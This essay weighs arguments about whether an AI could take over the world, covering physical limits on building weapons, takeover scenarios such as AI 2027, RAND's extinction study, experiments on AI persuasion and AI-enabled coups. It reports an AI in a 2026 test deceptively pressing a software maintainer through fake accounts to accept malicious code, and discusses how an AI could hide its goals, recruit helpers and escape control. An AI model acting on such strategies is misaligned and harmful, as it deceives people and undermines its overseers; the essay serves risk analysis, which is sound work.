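This trial exaggerates the delay in some ways. An AI building a weapon wouldn't ask a regulator for permission, and it wouldn't have to show a modest benefit in a slow disease, which is why the trial needs hundreds of patients and a year of treatment for each. But the trial also understates the delay, because Insilico can test openly, with the help of hospitals and willing patients, and chemical companies already know how to make pills. Someone building an entirely new kind of weapon might also have to invent the manufacturing process, while hiding the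 work from people who would try to stop it.

### Only one weapon has to work

The first commenter also argued that an AI could succeed even if intelligence can't replace experiment in general. If any of several advanced technologies, such as microscopic factories, fusion or bioengineering, could give the AI a huge advantage, only one of them has to be possible without much experimenting.

How much this helps depends on whether the technologies would fail for the same reason. For example, if ten technologies each have a 10 per cent chance of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But a shared obstacle, such as the time needed to build a factory, could block all ten. In every row below, each technology still has a 10 per cent chance of working overall.

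| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks all ten | Chance for each technology if it doesn't | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

Fodor's objections mostly concern the need for factories, materials, testing and practice, which would slow down almost any new machine. A long list of exotic machines should therefore worry us less than its length suggests.

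The obstacles differ from weapon to weapon, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might make them dangerous. It places cyberattacks and bioweapons in the near term, partly because much of the work is done in software, and nanoweapons in the long term. Fodor's examples of fighter jets and chip plants don't address hacking, which is on Karnofsky's list.

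The commenter also asked Fodor whether less exotic military technology would be enough to conquer the world. A developed country with a superintelligence's help might build a set of near-future weapons in months or years. The commenter still thought a military takeover unlikely, because an AI would have easier and safer methods.

### Building in the open

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed takeover story since Fodor's essay, largely avoids the problem of secrecy because its AI hides its goals but builds factories openly. In the story, an American company's AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then set up special economic zones, waive the usual rules and let AIs plan production.

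In *AI 2027*, human workers build the first factories under the AI's detailed instructions, and most of the new capacity is used to build more. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Such an economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it. *AI 2027* compares this buildup to the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War, and notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The AIs wait until mid-2030 to kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

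That is about two and a half years after superintelligence, well inside the first commenter's range and just below the range the commenter guessed for Fodor. *AI 2027* also partly accepts Fodor's point about physical delay. In the first half of 2028, its AIs do what feels to them like a century of thinking, but they still need two more years of building before they attack. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, explains in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the AI attacks only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. This requirement, which Fodor doesn't mention, makes a quick takeover harder, because an AI that killed everyone too early would lose the power stations and chip plants it depends on.

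The start of the robot boom in *AI 2027* looks optimistic. Its special economic zones reach a million robots a month within about half a year. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, building a factory takes two years or more in most Western countries and usually 10 to 12 months in China, where it can take as little as 6 to 9. In the most comparable wartime cases, demand sped up the growth of production by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Converting existing factories would save time, and superhuman planning might too, but America would still have to build much faster than usual. If nobody discovered the AI's intentions, a delay of a year or two would only postpone the takeover.

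One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows a more secretive fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from its company and works through people who mostly don't know whom they are helping. It needs little industry of its own at first. After it causes a pandemic, the survivors come to rely on AI and build the computers and robots it wants. In both stories people supply most of the early industry, so the plots depend heavily on the AI being able to get people to help it.

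Some critics object to takeover stories in general as well as to their details. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls the scenario speculation and gives its exact course a very small probability. The exact course of any long story is improbable, since each added detail makes it less likely. But Kokotajlo and colleagues present theirs as one of many possible futures, and a takeover wouldn't have to follow their plot. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer no theory that evidence could refute. Barnett and colleagues also expect a long period in which AIs are neither harmless nor unstoppable, giving people time to find and fix problems. The physical delays Fodor describes would lengthen that period. The extra time would help less if the AI behaved well throughout, as it appears to do in *AI 2027*.

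Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more specific objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet by 2029 the same world has cures for most diseases, which should make people much harder to kill with a biological weapon. The best reply is that the AIs control the medicine too. Buterin's point is strongest if people have defences, including other AIs, that the leading AI didn't design and can't switch off.

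### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report on the extinction risk from AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

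Vermeer and colleagues concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead. They found disease to be a plausible threat, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, though far stronger greenhouse gases made on an industrial scale could. To succeed, an AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and hide it, and keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer calls this immensely challenging but not impossible.

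RAND asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, which is harder than the takeover Fodor considered, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It points out that the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. The example shows how few deaths a surrender can require, but the Dutch also faced an invading army that could easily have killed more. An AI would need to make an equally believable threat, so Fodor's question of how it would build the weapons still applies. The group also objects that RAND had no reason to assume an AI would limit itself to three methods.

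Some of the detailed research Fodor asked for now exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, RAND studied the requirements for extinction, and Epoch AI has collected figures on factories and robots. Today's AI systems could not make humanity lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). There is still little public research on how long a particular weapon would take to get from idea to use. Some of that gap will probably remain, because a good enough answer would also help people who wanted to build the weapon.

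## Could an AI get large numbers of people to work for it?

Fodor thought an AI would have to rely on people for physical work, because engineers had found it extremely hard to give robots the fine motor control of a human hand. Karnofsky and others assumed that an AI could recruit helpers through deception, threats or promises, but Fodor doubted that people would follow an AI or that it would know how to lead them.

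Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler were intelligent, but Fodor thinks they shaped the world mainly because large numbers of people obeyed them. They won that obedience through personal presence, oratory and their own exploits, and he finds it much less clear that an AI could win it through text or video. An AI could put a human front man in charge, but it would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal. Governments could freeze its accounts if it paid its followers, or blockade it if it held territory. Fodor says an AI would need considerable effort to become as powerful as Vladimir Putin, who still struggles to impose his will on Russia and its neighbours.

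He also asks where an AI would learn to manipulate and manage people. He sees no obvious reason for developers to teach it these skills, and he thinks they are a poor fit for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. People pick up social skills over years of dealing with one another, and many clever, wealthy people never become good at them.

The first commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne. Some lost their power when the official ruler stopped listening, but others kept it. The commenter added that an AI might not even have to hide, and could lead a group of people like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who claimed in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. They also asked whether Fodor had found the human characters implausible in *Her*, a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his computer's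 operating system.

The commenter expected future AIs to learn manipulation by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people, and added that an AI unable to generalise to manipulation might not count as an AGI. This makes the skill part of the definition, which Fodor had complained about.

### Leaders nobody has met

Some people have built a following through text alone. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, dealt with collaborators only in writing, but volunteers wrote code and ran computers for the project. From 2017 an anonymous poster called Q attracted a large audience on online message boards, and some believers later joined the attack on the US Capitol. However, neither controlled their followers the way a general controls an army. Nakamoto withdrew in 2011 and others took over Bitcoin, while Q's readers largely decided for themselves what the messages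 meant.

An AI could also get a lot done by paying people who feel no loyalty to it. Builders put up warehouses for clients they have never met, and most employees do their jobs without being willing to risk their lives for their company. Fodor treats payment as bribery, which makes it sound less effective than it is. Loyalty becomes important when the work is dangerous or plainly criminal, or when the police order people to stop. Freezing the AI's accounts would end the ordinary work too, but someone would first have to discover that the AI controlled them.

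Changing people's opinions, making them care about a leader or an AI, and getting them to do months of risky, organised work are three different achievements. The leaders Fodor names managed all three. Researchers have measured changes of opinion thoroughly, attachment to some extent, and organised work hardly at all.

### Changing minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI built as a general assistant, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. This supports the first commenter's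 guess that persuasive skill would come with ordinary training.

The team also trained for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. It added less than a point for the leading commercial models. The persuading model does not learn from the scores, so the method is not quite reinforcement learning, but it shows that developers can measure success at persuasion and select for it, which Fodor had thought difficult. Developers would get scores much more slowly if the task were managing a secret organisation for a year.

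An AI probably does not need personal information about people to persuade them, either. In the *Science* study, such information never added more than a point to the persuasive effect. It seemed to matter more in a much smaller study, "On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4" (2025) by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, their odds of moving towards its position were 81 per cent higher than against a human. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.

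*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points. They then practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place, and lost again. In the last experiment, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

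| Effect compared with a neutral conversation | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |
| Extra donation out of £1 | 21.3p | 6.6p |

The opinion figures cover people who answered both times, and the human figures combine the debaters with other groups. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain such effects, but an AI that people talk to every day could test this.

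The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from volume. It sent 294 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. These results show that an AI can be very persuasive without personal presence, but they don't show that people would follow an AI leader at some risk to themselves, as Napoleon's army followed him.

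### From agreeing to acting

In two further experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

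So an AI looking for helpers might do better to search for people who already share some aim with it than to convert opponents. It would also have to ask for far more than a signature. The nearest thing to labour in any of these experiments was a dull task in the first one, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the charity behind the petition. Even for this task, which is far less demanding than building a weapon, a persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

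### Attachment

Later events support the commenter's point about *Her*. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. So many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and some of them said they had lost a friend. Earlier that year, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and to socialise less. The heavier use may not have come first, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

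Attachment has led some people to act on a chatbot's behalf. Lemoine said he had found LaMDA a lawyer, and Google dismissed him in July 2022 after he made his claims public. In "The Rise of Parasitic AI" (2025), the LessWrong writer Adele Lopez collected cases of users who posted manifestos for a persona their chatbot had adopted, or spread prompts meant to produce the same persona in other models. But Lopez gathered her cases from public posts, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, and posting online takes much less discipline than running a laboratory in secret.

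Having many users might make up for some of this. If one user in 10,000 would do something risky for an AI, a chatbot with 100 million users could in principle recruit 10,000 helpers. But it would be hard to find them without alarming the rest. If the AI openly asked everyone, newspapers would soon report it, so it would have to identify likely helpers from their conversations and approach them gradually.

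### The software maintainer

An AI has already tried to manipulate a real person without being instructed to. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) that during a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute also reported that the maintainer refused and that investigators found no resulting harm.

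The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and the model may have misunderstood its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, the model often reasoned on poor grounds that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

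The incident is relevant to Fodor's question of why an AI would have such skills, because AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. The incident also shows a way to do without the front man, since an AI can invent as many people as it needs. The invented people were not very convincing in this case, and a cautious human was enough to stop the attack.

### Needing fewer people

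Fodor's argument is much weaker if AIs can do the work themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. A leader whose army and civil service consisted of AIs loyal to him alone would not have to persuade anyone, and strikes would not hurt him. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

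Replacing people would also make a plot easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 per cent with 1,000 people, 37 per cent with 100, and 90 per cent with ten.

Davidson and his colleagues are mainly worried about human plotters, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, but they think most of their scenarios also apply to an AI acting for itself. Either could use the weapons and the loyal workforce. But a president can order the army to buy autonomous weapons, and a chief executive can replace staff with AIs and keep the best model for private use. An AI with no legal authority would have to wait for people to give AIs those jobs, or break into the systems that others had installed.

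The AI has one advantage over a human plotter, who has to build a secret loyalty into AI systems and get it past the security tests. Copies of a single AI might want the same thing from the start, though it is uncertain whether they would cooperate. In the July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. But they were all pursuing a task that people had set them, which is easier than agreeing on how to divide power after a takeover.

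The two dangers may also be hard to separate. A LessWrong commenter on the coup report pointed out that a person who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them, and can no longer easily use people to keep the AIs in check. That person would be at the mercy of the AIs, which is the reverse of Fodor's worry that an AI would be at the mercy of its front man.

An AI would need human workers until it had automated enough of the economy, as in *AI 2027*. But most of them would be doing their usual jobs for their usual employers, so the AI would depend more on them continuing to work than on them believing in it.

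### What makes people powerful

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) on the day Fodor posted his essay, and it gives his doubts a firmer basis. Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and coordinate, and that individual intelligence matters less. In her example, a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average modern American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

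If that is right, an AI's power will depend heavily on its place in society. People who are rich, trusted or in high office can do things that an equally clever outsider can't. AIs might have no property, vote or legal rights, and the money from their work would go to their owners. The coup argument fits human plotters better than an AI acting alone partly because the owners already have the standing that the AI would lack.

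But Grace's point about cooperation is strongest against the scenario of a single clever machine. Karnofsky's many AIs could form something like a society of their own, and Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. She concludes that AIs of roughly human ability would gain power less easily than people imagine, but she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

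Grace's argument about trust is harder to answer. Employers can't see what an AI wants, so she expects them to prefer humans with good tools wherever trust matters and the AI is only slightly better. That would keep AIs out of the posts they would need. But this protection weakens as the AI's advantage grows, because at some point an employer will accept the risk. It also depends on people staying suspicious. Grace imagines a world in which AIs are very persuasive speakers, and the main thing that stops people from handing them power is a widespread understanding that they want it for pointless ends. If an AI could talk people out of that belief, it would have much less need for Napoleon's other abilities.
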